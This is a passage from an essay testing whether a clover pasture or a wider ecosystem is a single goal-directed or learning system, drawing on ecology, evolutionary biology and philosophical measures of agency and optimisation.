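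So the joined unit in an old pasture is probably no bigger than a dinner plate. The clone may cover more ground, but a piece attacked by caterpillars can't send a signal through the sap to a separate piece. Breaking into pieces may also help limit the spread of disease. *Clonal integration beyond resource sharing* points out that the vessels joining the plants of a clone are likely to transport pathogens as well as defence signals.

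Magori, Oborny and colleagues (2003) note in *Cooperation and competition in heterogeneous environments* that clonal plant species vary greatly in how closely their parts work together. The unity of a clone is therefore a matter of degree, and in white clover it declines with age.

### From one clone to all the clover

A pasture contains many white clover clones, thoroughly mixed together. In *Quantifying Spatial and Temporal Genotypic Changes in White Clover Populations*, Gustine and Sanderson (2001) sampled leaves from four plots of 2.8 square metres in a grazed pasture, at up to 37 points in each, between April and October 1997. They used genetic markers to tell the clones apart. On each of the eight sampling dates, the chance that two sampled plants belonged to different clones was between 89% and 99%.

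Clones depend on one another for pollen, but they also compete for light and space, and in mixed plantings the larger genotypes grow more at the expense of the smaller ones. The clover population evolves as some clones leave more descendants than others, but this is selection among clones within the population. For selection to act on the population as a whole, populations would have to compete and found new populations that resembled them.

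### Why the evidence stops at the clone

The caterpillar experiments support treating a joined clone as one unit, because the signal travels through the runners that connect the plants, and the plants at both ends have the same genes. No runner connects clover to grass or to a bee. Someone defending the whole field as one system could point out that information also passes between species by other routes. UC Davis' *Plant Neighbors Transmit Airborne Warnings* reports that when researchers clipped sagebrush to imitate insect damage, it gave off a chemical known to trigger a defensive response in nearby wild tobacco.

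Dodder, a parasitic vine that taps the sap of other plants, can connect two plants by attaching itself to both at once. *Herbivory-induced systemic signals are likely to be evolutionarily conserved in euphyllophytes* reports that simulated insect damage sets off signalling between plants as distantly related as maize and thale cress, a small relative of mustard, when dodder connects them. Sharing a parasite doesn't make maize and thale cress one organism. Information flow is therefore the weakest of the tests, and a pasture needs to pass at least one of the others.

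A field of clover does badly on shared fate. If a disease kills the clover, the grass spreads into the gaps, at least until the nitrogen runs low. The root bacteria can survive in soil without clover. Clover seeds don't carry the bacteria, so each seedling has to pick them up from the soil or from a coating the seed company added.

Selection on a pasture as a whole is harder still to find, because pastures don't have offspring. An ant colony is a much clearer case, since most of its workers pass on their genes only through relatives who reproduce. In *Artificial ecosystem selection* (2000), Swenson, Wilson and Elias grew plants in pots, took soil from the pots with the largest or smallest plants, and used it to start the next round. Over repeated rounds, the soil communities diverged in their effect on plant growth. Selection on an ecosystem is therefore possible, but here the experimenters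 chose which soil communities to reproduce and reproduced them by hand. Nobody has shown that anything similar happens to pastures without human help.

### Clements, Gleason and the plant community

Ecologists argued about the unity of plant communities long before anyone called them intelligent. The American botanist Frederic Clements claimed in *Plant Succession* (1916) that a community is literally an organism: "As an organism, the formation arises, grows, matures, and dies." He was thinking of succession, in which one set of plants replaces another on bare or damaged ground. After a fire, for example, weeds may give way to shrubs and then to trees, until the vegetation reaches a stable "climax" suited to the climate. Clements compared this to an organism growing to adulthood.

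Henry Gleason, another American botanist, disagreed. In *The Individualistic Concept of the Plant Association* (1926), he argued that a community consists of whichever species have reached a place and can live there. Seeds arrive partly by luck, and each species tolerates its own range of conditions, so "every species of plant is a law unto itself". On this view, plants that grow together share a location but don't form a larger whole.

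These views predict different patterns of species on a mountainside. If communities are organisms, their species should appear and disappear together, with fairly sharp boundaries between communities. In the 1950s Robert Whittaker counted trees along the slopes of the Great Smoky Mountains and found that species mostly became common and then rare at different points, as Gleason would expect. Pollen preserved in lake mud later showed a similar pattern over time. After the last ice age, North American tree species spread at different speeds and by different routes, and some ancient forests combined species that rarely grow together today. Species can therefore leave one community and join another, whereas an animal's organs don't separate and join other animals.

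The word "ecosystem" comes from this dispute. The British ecologist Arthur Tansley introduced it in a 1935 paper because he wanted a term that did not imply a single creature. The paper criticised the habit of calling communities organisms, although Tansley was willing to call them "quasi-organisms".

Most ecologists are now much closer to Gleason than to Clements, but they think interactions between species matter more than Gleason allowed. In *Superorganisms or loose collections of species?* (2019), Liautaud and colleagues used a mathematical model of competing species to show that both patterns can occur. Weak, uniform competition produced gradual change along a slope, while competition that varied greatly in strength produced distinct communities with sharp boundaries. Those boundaries came from competition, so even a community with a clear edge need not be a cooperative whole. The clear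 edge of a clover field usually comes from a fence, which doesn't show that the plants cooperate either.

### The fungi that join forest trees

People who believe forests are intelligent often answer that fungi provide the missing connection. Mycorrhizal fungi live on or in the roots of most trees and supply minerals and water in return for sugar. One fungus can connect the roots of several trees, forming what biologists call a common mycorrhizal network. Clover and ryegrass also have fungi of this general kind, so if the argument works for a forest, it might work for a pasture.

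Simard and colleagues published the most famous experiment in Nature in 1997. They grew seedlings of paper birch and Douglas fir together outdoors, with western red cedar as a comparison because its roots host different fungi. They gave the birch and the fir carbon dioxide containing different carbon isotopes to track carbon moving in both directions. On average, the fir had a net gain equal to 6% of the labelled carbon it took up by photosynthesis. The amount depended on how heavily they shaded the fir. The cedar absorbed only a little of the labelled carbon, so the team concluded that most of the transfer between birch and fir had gone through fungi.

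The experiment's conclusion about the route depends heavily on the comparison with cedar. Carbon can also pass from one root to another through the soil, without a continuous fungal thread, and cedar may be worse than fir at picking it up. The result also doesn't show whether the extra carbon helped the fir grow or survive.

In 2023 Justine Karst, Melanie Jones and Jason Hoeksema reviewed the later field research in Nature Ecology & Evolution. Jones had been one of Simard's co-authors in 1997. The three reviewers accept that the networks exist, but they found too little evidence to say that the networks are widespread in forests, or that resources moving through them generally help seedlings. They found no peer-reviewed evidence that mature trees favour their own offspring through the networks. They also looked at how scientists cite the field studies, and reported that unsupported claims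 had doubled over 25 years. Karst thinks many popular ideas about the fungi are "ahead of the science", according to the University of Alberta's *Do trees really ‘talk’ to each other through underground fungal networks?* (2023).

Other researchers thought this scepticism went too far. In *Belowground carbon transfer across mycorrhizal networks among trees*, Klein, Rog and colleagues (2023) defended carbon transfer as "facts, not fantasy", citing laboratory work more than half a century old and later field studies. In one of the most striking field studies, Klein, Siegwolf and Körner (2016) labelled the carbon that 40-metre spruces took in and later found it in the fine roots of neighbouring beech, pine and larch. They estimated that 40% of the carbon in those roots came from other trees. A sceptic can reply that fine roots contain fungal tissue, so the carbon may have reached the fungus without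 feeding the tree.

The argument was still unsettled in 2026. *Fungi between threat and promise*, a review from February of that year, says that researchers are re-evaluating broad claims about trees sharing carbon or information. It calls for experiments that combine isotope tracing with barriers that control which connections can form. That seems right, because tracing alone shows where the carbon went but often not how it got there.

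Even if Simard is right about the carbon, a forest may not be one system. Ghost pipe, a pale woodland plant without chlorophyll, gets its sugar from trees through shared fungi. Botanists regard it as a parasite because it takes carbon and gives the trees no known benefit. Shared fungi can carry carbon between organisms with opposing interests, so anyone who claims that a forest is one system needs evidence that the transfers serve the forest as a whole.

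### Brains are made of separate cells too

The best reply from someone who considers the field one system is that a brain also consists of separate cells. No single neuron understands a sentence, yet people generally accept that a brain is one system. If billions of simple cells can form a mind, it may seem arbitrary to deny that the field is one system just because its parts are separate organisms.

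A field of clover could be a single system even though it is made of parts and works slowly. Its sap moves at about five to ten centimetres an hour, while fast nerve fibres carry signals at around a hundred metres a second.

Neurons are bound together because they depend on the same animal to survive and pass on their genes. If the heart stops, they start dying within minutes. They all descend from one fertilised egg and carry nearly the same genes. A mature neuron doesn't divide, so its genes reach the next generation only if the animal or its relatives reproduce. Selection has therefore favoured neurons that serve the animal, and their connections form a network that controls one body. In a meadow, by contrast, the grass can set seed while the clover dies out, and a bee can leave for the next field.

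Separate organisms can merge into one. Mitochondria, the structures that release energy inside our cells, descend from free-living bacteria, but they can no longer live alone, and animals usually inherit them from their mothers in the egg. Clover's root bacteria can still live without the plant. The case for treating clover and its bacteria as one organism would be much stronger if clover seeds always carried the bacteria and the bacteria could live nowhere else.

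A harder objection is that Bostrom's definition allows networked computers to count as an intellect, and computers share neither genes nor a fate. If a data centre doesn't need an evolutionary history, it would be unfair to require one of a pasture. But selection is only one way to make parts work together. Engineers can also do it by design, as when they arrange computers to solve the same problem. The closest equivalent in a pasture is the farmer, who chooses the seed mixture and decides when the sheep come in. Including the farmer makes the field look much more like an organised whole, but it also adds a human brain that does most of the organising.

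## Testing whether the system pursues goals

Recovery alone can't show that a system has a goal, since even a cork pushed underwater returns to where it was. A pasture can recover without the farmer. Sheep crop it to within a few centimetres of the ground and a hard winter kills much of the clover, but a year or two later the clover is often back. Markowitz sees something like purpose in this kind of persistence, and writes that forests, reefs and other long-lived systems behave like "organisms whose only ambition is to keep living" without doing needless harm.

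We should say the pasture has a goal only if that predicts its behaviour better than some simpler mechanism does, so we first need to know what that mechanism would be.

### Why clover and grass take turns

Clover has an advantage over grass in nitrogen-poor soil because its bacteria supply it with nitrogen. Dead clover and sheep dung and urine then add nitrogen to the soil, so the grass grows taller and shades the clover. With less clover, the soil gains less nitrogen, and rain keeps washing some away. Eventually the soil is poor again and the clover recovers.

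Schwinning and Parsons (1996), in *Analysis of the coexistence mechanisms for grasses and legumes in grazing systems*, built a mathematical model of this cycle. In their model, the swings arise from the way grass exploits the nitrogen that the legume fixes. The mixture oscillates if the legume competes badly for light, but settles down if it competes well. The swings can become large when the plants respond late to a change, which they do in the model because they store carbon and nitrogen and can keep growing after the supply has fallen.

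The share of clover in real pastures does oscillate. In *Soil N contributes to the oscillations of the white clover content*, Loiseau, Soussana and colleagues (2001) grew clover and ryegrass together for five years on soils that supplied different amounts of nitrogen. The clover's share rose and fell over a two-year period, and the effect of the original difference between the soils alternately disappeared and returned. The researchers concluded that nitrogen was partly responsible.

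Rich soil probably doesn't fully explain why clover declines. In *Fluctuations in White Clover Content of Sheep Grazed Swards*, Fothergill, Davies and Morgan followed a Welsh hill pasture for eight years. On plots that received lime, phosphate and potassium but no nitrogen fertiliser, the total length of clover runners fell by 68% in one winter and by 55% in a summer less than three years later. Bent grass, which tolerates poor soil, was dominant during the second fall. If rich soil had been the cause, the dominant grass should have been ryegrass, which thrives in rich soil. They suspect that clover breaks into small pieces every winter and that heavy grazing then stopped the pieces from building up again.

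### A model with no target in it

A much simpler model shows how such a cycle can settle down by itself. Its numbers are invented and describe no actual pasture. Let *n* be the amount by which soil nitrogen is above its equilibrium level, and *c* the amount by which the clover's share is above its own equilibrium, with negative numbers for amounts below. From one step to the next:

next *n* = 0.8*n* + 0.5*c*

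next *c* = 0.8*c* − 0.3*n*

The two 0.8s mean that each deviation would shrink by a fifth per step if left alone. The 0.5 stands for the nitrogen that extra clover adds, and the −0.3 for the clover that grass crowds out when the soil is rich. Suppose a sheep urinates on a patch in equilibrium and raises *n* to 1:

| Step | Soil nitrogen, *n* | Clover share, *c* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
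| 1 | 0.80 | −0.30 |
| 2 | 0.49 | −0.48 |
| 3 | 0.15 | −0.53 |
| 4 | −0.14 | −0.47 |

By the fourth step, nitrogen has fallen below its equilibrium level. It keeps falling to about −0.45 at step six, then rises to a peak of about 0.2 at step thirteen. Each swing is smaller than the last, a pattern called a damped oscillation.

Neither equation compares the nitrogen in the soil with a target level. Zero looks special only because *n* and *c* measure distance from equilibrium, which is just the point where gains and losses balance.

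An advocate could reply that the clover still regulates the soil, which is true in a sense. Schwinning and Parsons write that the mix of species regulates the soil's mineral nitrogen where the two species can coexist. In the invented model, suppose the farmer adds 0.2 units of fertiliser at every step. If the clover did not respond, nitrogen would settle at 1. Because the clover declines, nitrogen settles at 0.21 instead, so the clover's response cancels nearly four fifths of the effect.

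But the nitrogen never fully returns to its old level. A chemical mixture in equilibrium also cancels part of any disturbance, and chemists don't conclude that it has a goal. Some simple heating controls leave a similar gap between the set temperature and the actual one, so the gap doesn't rule out a goal. Still, it seems a system can cancel most of a disturbance without having a goal.

A whole field can also look steady when none of its patches is. If one patch in the model starts at *n* = 1 and another at *n* = −1, both swing, but their average is zero at every step. Schwinning and Parsons found something similar in their larger model, where urine falling at random kept each patch from settling down but also put the patches out of step, which steadied the whole field.

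Their companion paper of the same year, *A spatially explicit population model of stoloniferous N-fixing legumes in mixed pasture*, shows that a disturbance affecting every patch at once, such as a winter that kills clover everywhere or fertiliser spread over the whole field in spring, can produce lasting swings in the total. If the field controlled its total clover content, we would expect it to have some way of dealing with these events, but a field that is steady only because its patches average out has none.

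### Many starting points and few end points

Alex Flint's 2020 essay *The ground of optimization* proposes a test that the clover model passes. Flint calls something an optimising system if it tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a much larger set, even when something disturbs it. One of his examples is a computer program that finds the square root of two by improving a guess. If someone overwrites the guess while it runs, the program still reaches the right answer. Another example is a team of builders, who will put back a wall that someone removes overnight.

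Billiard balls fail the test, because nudging one makes them all come to rest somewhere else. A satellite also fails, because it stays in its new orbit after a push. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but the water was there to begin with and would not return if it got out.

The clover model passes Flint's test because it spirals to the same point from any starting state, and extra urine only delays this. Flint accepts that a ball in a valley passes too. He treats optimisation as a matter of degree and says that a tree is an optimising system but not a goal-directed agent. Passing his test is therefore not enough to show that a field has a goal.

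He also suggests three ways in which optimising systems differ, which are more informative about a pasture. One is robustness, the variety and size of the disturbances a system can absorb. A pasture can absorb grazing and the odd drought, but in much of Britain it depends on the sheep to remain a clover field, because shrubs and then trees take over if they leave for good.

Duality is how clearly we can separate the part that does the optimising from the part it works on. A robot moving a vase is easy to separate from the vase, while neither a tree nor a pasture divides in this way. (Natural selection produced the tree, but Flint points out that it isn't what makes this particular tree grow.)

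A system is retargetable if a microscopic change can give it a different target while everything else goes on working. Changing a few memory registers can make the robot take the vase somewhere else, but no such change will make a ball roll to a different spot. A tree is in between, since retargeting it would mean altering the DNA in all its cells. Retargetability is probably the most useful of the three for finding goals, because a stored goal can be changed without rebuilding the machinery that pursues it. A farmer can shift a pasture's balance by spreading fertiliser or sowing another variety, but that means changing the soil or the plants throughout the field.

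### Counting optimisation in bits

Yudkowsky's 2008 post *Measuring Optimization Power* measures how small a target a process hits. The method ranks all the possible outcomes from best to worst, then takes the share of them that rank at least as high as the actual outcome. The process's optimisation power is −log₂ of that share. If one outcome in 1,024 ranks at least that high, the optimisation power is 10 bits, because 1,024 is 2¹⁰. If half do, it is 1 bit.

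The calculation needs a preference order, and nobody has supplied one for a field of clover. Suppose we divide the possible states of the clover model into 1,024 equally likely squares, with 32 levels of nitrogen and 32 of clover. The model always ends up in the same square near the middle, but its score depends on how we rank the squares. If we rank that balanced state first, the model scores 10 bits. If we rank states by how much clover they contain, about half of them rank at least as high, so it scores about 1 bit. If we rank the balanced state last, it scores zero.

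People who study pastures could reasonably choose different rankings. Farmers want plenty of clover all the time, so fluctuations in the amount of clover annoy them. But Fothergill and colleagues mention a suggestion that the fluctuations are a sign of a mixture working well, because the grass is getting as much as it can out of the clover's nitrogen.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a review of several proposed measures, also assumes a default, which is a probability for each outcome if the agent does nothing or takes some standard action. We can usually imagine this for a person, but it is much less clear what it would mean for a pasture to do nothing, since the plants' growth is both the supposed action and its result.

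We rarely know a system's preference order at the start, so Yudkowsky suggests inferring one from part of the evidence and checking it against the rest. Assuming a goal is useful if it makes the whole description of events shorter. He gives the example of a coin that always lands heads, which we can describe without adding that it wants to. Describing a system in terms of goals helps when we can predict a narrow final result but not the detailed steps leading to it. For example, a novice playing a chess champion can predict the loss but not the moves that will lead to it.

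Two lines of arithmetic predict every step of the clover model. A real pasture is far less predictable, in its result as well as its steps. Schwinning and Parsons offer their work partly as an explanation of why some mixtures of grass and legumes seem so unpredictable. Attributing a goal to the pasture would not help much if it left us just as unsure how much clover there would be in three years.

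A further difficulty, raised by a reader of Yudkowsky's post, is that if we know any optimiser present would achieve at least 100 bits, a result of 10 bits is evidence that there isn't one. This is a serious problem for the claim that the field is superintelligent, because if an intellect far beyond ours were managing the nitrogen, we would expect it to do better than a wobble that slowly dies away.

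### Whether assuming goals improves prediction

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's test relies entirely on prediction. We can predict what a thing will do from its physics, or from what it was designed to do, as most of us do with an alarm clock. We can also take the intentional stance, which means treating the thing as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want, and predicting that it will act accordingly. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) argues that if this strategy yields many reliable predictions of a thing's behaviour, the thing really has beliefs.

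He says the strategy works for clams, thermostats and even plants. For places with late spring storms, he advises growing apple varieties that are "particularly cautious about concluding that it is spring".

Stephen Stich's critique, *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), quotes a stricter condition of Dennett's, that the intentional stance should predict the behaviour "most efficiently". The philosopher Bennett's *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* explains when it might do so. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many sights and smells. Saying that it is looking for food connects all these behaviours, which no single physical mechanism does. A basic thermostat has one mechanism, so mentioning its goal doesn't connect anything more.

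A clover plant meets Bennett's condition better than the field does. It forms fewer nodules when nitrogen is plentiful, and plants short of nitrogen generally put more of their growth into roots. Toby Kiers and colleagues reported in 2003 that soybeans also cut the oxygen supply to nodules that fix no nitrogen. If clover does the same, then the goal "get enough nitrogen without wasting sugar" brings together several separate responses. The field has no comparable set of responses. The clover declines because grass shades it, and the grass later declines for lack of nitrogen.

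Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's idea into a calculation. They describe a "device" by a rule that gives an output for each input, and an "agent" by a goal, together with the assumption that it usually picks one of the best actions for reaching that goal. The observer starts with even odds between the two and updates them with Bayes' rule:

P(agent, given the behaviour) = *A* / (*A* + *D*)

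Here *A* is the probability that an agent would behave in the observed way, averaged over its possible goals, and *D* is the same probability for a device, averaged over its possible rules.

The researchers tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. An agent could have any of four goals, one for each balloon. A device could respond only to the square in front of it and its own last move. That gives 24 situations with four possible moves in each, so there are 4²⁴ (nearly 300 trillion) different rules.

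When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds favoured an agent by about 900 to one. It still counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, though 36 would have been enough. When it went round in circles for 25 steps, the odds favoured a device by more than a hundred million to one. It also counted as a device when it followed the walls, because the rule "when there is a wall in front, turn right" explained its path far better than a goal of avoiding them.

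Orseau and colleagues also discuss a falling stone. Someone who says the stone wants to reach the ground still has to explain why it follows a parabola. The clover model's overshoot raises the same difficulty. If the patch wanted its nitrogen at the equilibrium level, we would expect the nitrogen to stop there. One could add that the patch reacts slowly and always goes too far, but that just restates the two equations and adds a desire.

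Another of their examples gives an advocate some support. Part of AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, simply reacts to the position on the board. A mechanical description of it is an enormous list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts its moves well. A purely reactive system can therefore look much more like an agent than a device. A real pasture is also enormously complicated, so a short statement of its goal might predict its behavior equally well. The advocate would have to say what the goal is and show that it predicts the pasture better than a model like Schwinning and Parsons' does.

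### Does a river have a goal?

Markowitz remarks that water finds its way round obstacles, and takes this as a sign of intelligence. The remark is true, but hardly anyone else draws that conclusion from it, which makes it a hard case for these tests.

A river passes Flint's test easily. Rain that falls anywhere in its catchment tends to end up at the same mouth, and if a landslide blocks the channel, the water rises until it spills over. The river also scores well on Yudkowsky's measure if we rank outcomes by how low the water gets, since most places the water could be are higher than the sea. However, his remark about the coin excludes the river, because "water runs downhill" already explains everything that the goal would.

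Dennett's looser version would probably count the river as pursuing a goal. An electrician once told him that lightning "always wants to find the best way to ground" but sometimes gets tricked into taking a worse path, and this helped Dennett understand how to protect his water pump. The same reasoning seems to apply to water. But Orseau and colleagues' test would almost certainly class a river as a device rather than an agent, because "flow to the lowest nearby point" is a very short rule.

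A system following the rule behaves differently from one pursuing the goal when the only way down begins with a climb. William James drew this distinction in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). Iron filings move towards a magnet, but if you put a card in between, they press against it for ever. Romeo looks for a way over the wall between himself and Juliet. Like the filings, water in a mountain hollow can stay behind a lip of rock one metre high for thousands of years, even though there is a valley to run down on the other side.

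The river counts as pursuing a goal if the test is based only on where things end up, but not if the test also requires ruling out simpler explanations. Simard argues that forests are resilient and so have one of the hallmarks of intelligence. Her argument relies on the weaker kind of test unless she can show that a goal is needed to explain how forests recover.

### Recent work on measuring agency

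AI researchers have recently returned to these questions to find out which of their systems pursue goals. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, and that we can only measure how well a formal model fits a system. Orseau and colleagues would largely agree, since the probability they calculate depends on what the observer knows beforehand. But some models fit much better than others, by a factor of more than a hundred million in the circling example, so calling a pasture goal-directed is not necessarily as legitimate as denying it.

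In the Alignment Forum discussion *There's no observer-independent fact of the matter*, one commenter accepts the intentional stance as an account of what people mean by agency but doesn't think it can support arguments about AI risk. Even if treating a system as an agent has predicted its behavior well so far, it might fail in a new situation, and we can't tell whether it will unless we know why it worked. Similarly, "the field wants balance" might be a fair summary of how a pasture behaved over ten ordinary years but useless for predicting how it will respond to a record drought.

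Some recent criteria are much stricter than Dennett's. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) requires an agent to have a lasting, measurable effect on its surroundings, to keep track of their state, and to pursue objectives through multi-step planning, "not just optimization". A clover field affects its surroundings, but nothing in the nitrogen cycle resembles a plan. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a collection of such measures, includes one by Chiappetta and Mahari that rates a system's purpose, foresight, volition, commitment over time and coherence. The clover model fits the lowest level for purpose, "No goal representation; behavior purely reactive".

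Both works were written with AI systems in mind. *A Matter of Time* (2026) is more suitable for plants because its account of goals starts from living things. It describes goal-directedness as the tendency of a self-maintaining organisation to preserve or restore the conditions it needs to survive. A clover plant plausibly qualifies, but a pasture is a doubtful case because it depends so much on the sheep. Agency in the paper's strong sense also requires the system to adjust to things that have not happened yet. Clover leaves that fold before dark might be a small example, but the clover and grass in the cycle respond only to conditions that already exist.

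### Levin's scale of goals

Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University, finds goals in many places where his colleagues see only mechanisms. *Does a Worm Have Thoughts?*, McCormick's interview for LIFE magazine, describes the measure Levin uses, the "cognitive light cone", which is the outer limit, in space and time, of the goals that something can care about and work towards. A molecule might have a tiny cone and a cell a larger one. A person's is larger still, and a monk who truly cares about all living things has one of the largest.

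Levin has better evidence than most people who argue for unusual minds. In a 2012 study, he and two collaborators disrupted the electrical signals in frog embryos so that parts of the face formed in the wrong shapes and places. They measured 32 points on each face over several months. The misplaced parts moved by unusual routes until the faces were much closer to normal. If each part had made a fixed series of movements, it would have ended up in the wrong place.

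His laboratory has also made flatworms with two heads without altering their genes. The researchers briefly disturbed the electrical signals between the cells of a worm regrowing its tail, and it grew a second head there instead. When they cut both heads off and left the worm in plain water, it grew two again. This comes close to Flint's retargetability, since a brief intervention gave the worm a new end point and the same repair process then kept returning to it. It is much stronger evidence of a stored goal than anything in the nitrogen cycle, although a sceptic can say that the worm just has two stable states, as a light switch does.

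Levin goes much further, telling McCormick that "There are no dumb machines!" If everything has a place on the scale, being on it means little, and what matters is how far a thing's goals reach in space and time. If we count a steady nitrogen supply as a goal of the pasture, that goal would extend a few metres and a few years. People save for retirement and worry about the climate in 2100, so a superintelligence would presumably need goals that reach at least as far.

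### Gaia and Daisyworld

In the 1970s, the British chemist James Lovelock and the American microbiologist Lynn Margulis developed the Gaia hypothesis, which holds that the whole Earth regulates itself. They proposed that living things, together with the air, oceans and rocks, keep the planet fit for life. The Sun has become roughly 30% brighter since the Earth formed, yet for most of that time the oceans have neither frozen over nor boiled away. Oxygen and methane react and use each other up, but the air contains both because living things keep replacing them.

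Two biologists objected that evolution could not have produced such a system. Ford Doolittle argued in 1981 that organisms have no foresight and no way to act for the good of the planet. Richard Dawkins added in *The Extended Phenotype* (1982) that natural selection could produce one only if there were many planets, and the badly regulated ones died while the others reproduced. He also pointed out that a plant that spent energy making a gas for everyone's benefit would lose out to neighbours that didn't.

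Andrew Watson and Lovelock replied in 1983 with a model called Daisyworld, an imaginary planet where only black and white daisies grow. Both kinds grow best at 22.5 °C and not at all below 5 °C or above 40 °C. Black daisies absorb more sunlight than bare ground, so they warm their surroundings, while white daisies reflect more and cool them.

The planet's sun slowly brightens. At first it is so dim that black daisies do better, because they keep themselves warm, and as they spread they warm the whole planet. Later, when too much heat becomes the problem, white daisies take over and cool the planet. The temperature stays fairly close to 22.5 °C over a wide range of brightness, until even a planet covered in white daisies is too hot. Then the daisies die out and the temperature jumps.

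Daisyworld addresses much of Doolittle's and Dawkins's criticism, because no daisy plans ahead or makes a sacrifice, and there is only one planet. But the result depends on the model's assumptions. In 1998 David Robertson and Joseph Robinson let the daisies evolve to prefer whatever temperature they experienced, and the regulation largely disappeared. Doolittle later became more sympathetic to Gaia. In 2014 he suggested that selection might work through survival alone, because stable systems last longer even if they never reproduce.

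Lovelock denied ever claiming that the planet had foresight or purpose, and Daisyworld defends Gaia by showing that regulation doesn't require a goal. How daisies grow and reflect light is enough to predict both the steady temperature and the sudden collapse, so saying that the planet wants to be at 22.5 °C adds nothing. The clover cycle works in a similar way, with nitrogen in place of heat. Daisyworld is therefore evidence that a planet could be stable, but not that ecosystems pursue goals.

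### Intelligence at the scale of a planet

In *Intelligence as a planetary scale process* (2022), Adam Frank, David Grinspoon and Sara Walker require more than stability for a planet to be intelligent. A planet would qualify if its inhabitants acquired knowledge collectively and applied it across the whole planet, in a way that became part of how the planet works. Frank, Grinspoon and Walker are interested in information that affects whether the system survives. In principle, one could look for such information by scrambling it and seeing whether the system does worse.

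Frank and his colleagues describe four stages. In the first, life has little influence on its planet, and in the second, it shapes the air and oceans. In the third, a technological species appears and changes the planet without sustaining it. In the fourth, its technology helps to keep the planet habitable. They put the present Earth in the third stage and don't think it has planetary intelligence yet.

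Even if the Earth did qualify, it wouldn't follow that a field of clover did. Flint discusses a puzzle by Daniel Filan about a man who is working to make money and could not do so without his liver. The man and the economy around him move towards a state in which he has more money, but Flint thinks it makes no sense to ask whether the liver is the part that does the optimising. A clover field that helped to keep the planet's nitrogen in balance would be in much the same position as the liver.

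## Testing whether an ecosystem learns

A pasture could learn without pursuing a goal. Some very simple artificial neural networks store memories without a target or reward, and several biologists argue that species living together can do the same.

Learning here means that past events improve a system's later behaviour. A connected clover clone learns a little in this sense, since its leaves stay less palatable for weeks after a caterpillar attack. But that is a temporary response by one plant body, and people who say that nature learns usually mean something larger. Some mean that evolution is a kind of learning, and others mean that a whole community of species can remember.

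### Cyanide in town and country

Some white clover plants release hydrogen cyanide when an animal bites them, which deters many grazers. A plant needs working copies of two genes to do this. One lets it make a harmless compound that contains cyanide, and the other makes the enzyme that releases the poison when a bite breaks the cells open. Many plants lack a working copy of one or both, so poisonous and harmless clover often grow side by side.

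Santangelo, Ness and colleagues (2022), in *Global urban environmental change drives adaptation in white clover*, tested whether growing in a city changes the balance. They collected 110,019 plants from 6,169 sites in and around 160 cities in 26 countries. In each city the sites formed a line from the centre to the countryside, half of it in built-up areas. The researchers then tested every plant for cyanide.

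On average, a plant at the rural end was 44% more likely to produce cyanide than one in the city centre. Cyanide production was significantly less common toward the centre in 62 of the 160 cities and significantly more common there in 13, while the other 85 had no significant trend. At the threshold the researchers used, chance alone would produce about eight significant trends, roughly four in each direction. Chance therefore can't explain the 62 cities where cyanide production fell toward the centre, and it probably doesn't explain all 13 where it rose.

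The trend could still have arisen without selection. Small populations lose genes by chance, and because clover needs both genes to make cyanide, losing either one removes it. If city clover lived in small, isolated patches, it would tend to lose its cyanide even if cyanide made no difference to survival. To check this, the team sequenced the genomes of 2,074 plants from 26 of the cities. Urban clover was as genetically diverse as rural clover and closely related to it, which suggests that the two interbreed a great deal. Interbreeding would normally erase a difference between urban and rural plants, so something must be maintaining it, and selection is by far the most likely cause.

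The cause of the selection is less clear. Santangelo and colleagues think that grazing in the countryside selects for clover that makes cyanide, and that drought matters more where vegetation is sparse along the whole line. But drought and vegetation together accounted for only 11.3% of the variation in the strength of the trend. An earlier explanation was winter cold, since the cyanide system makes clover less able to survive freezing. *Socio‐eco‐evolutionary dynamics in cities*, a 2020 review, still favoured that explanation, but temperature and snow did not explain the worldwide pattern. Temperature and snow may matter regionally. *Predicting the strength of urban‐rural clines in a Mendelian polymorphism* found trends in about half of the cities studied in eastern North America, with the steepest in the warmest places.

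Clover populations therefore carry some information about where they grow. Someone who knew only the share of poisonous plants at a site could guess slightly better than chance whether it was in town. The change also benefits the plants, at least on average, so a clover population arguably meets the definition of learning. No individual plant learned anything, because each one inherits its versions of the two genes and keeps them for life. Selection also didn't create a new trait in these cities, since plants without the genes already grew all over the world.

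### Evolution as a learning process

In *How Can Evolution Learn?*, Watson and Szathmáry (2016) make the more ambitious claim that recent results formally link evolution to learning. Learning theory explains how small adjustments, each a response to success or failure, can add up to knowledge that guides later behaviour. Watson and Szathmáry argue that the link could explain how evolution produces "such apparently intelligent designs".

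Genes turn one another up and down, and mutations can alter how strongly they do so. The World Economic Forum's *Could evolution be smarter than we thought?* (2016), a popular account by researchers working on the idea, compares these links between genes with the connections in a neural network. Natural selection changes the links in directions that increase fitness, much as training changes a network's connections in directions that increase reward.

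Past selection can influence which new variants appear. Suppose the same genes control the lengths of an animal's left and right legs. A single mutation can lengthen both, so the animal's descendants will often include some with longer legs but rarely any with lopsided ones. If selection produced that link because lopsided animals ran badly, then evolution has, in a sense, learned to produce fewer of them. Biologists call this capacity to produce useful variation evolvability.

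Learning can also go wrong by memorising. Frank (2026), in *Generalization as the great leap in evolvability*, contrasts a nervous system that recognises only the exact outline of a rattlesnake with one that recognises snakes in general. Very large neural networks often handle new examples better than smaller ones, although researchers used to expect large networks to memorise their training examples. Frank thinks larger networks of genes should also generalise better, so yeast should generalise better than bacteria, and animals and plants better than yeast. This is a prediction from theory, and he presents no new data.

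The city clover looks more like a case of memorising, by Frank's distinction. The share of poisonous plants reflects past grazing and drought, and would not help against a new kind of threat. Clover's response to caterpillars is more general, because a plant switches it on when attacked, even where its ancestors never met that insect.

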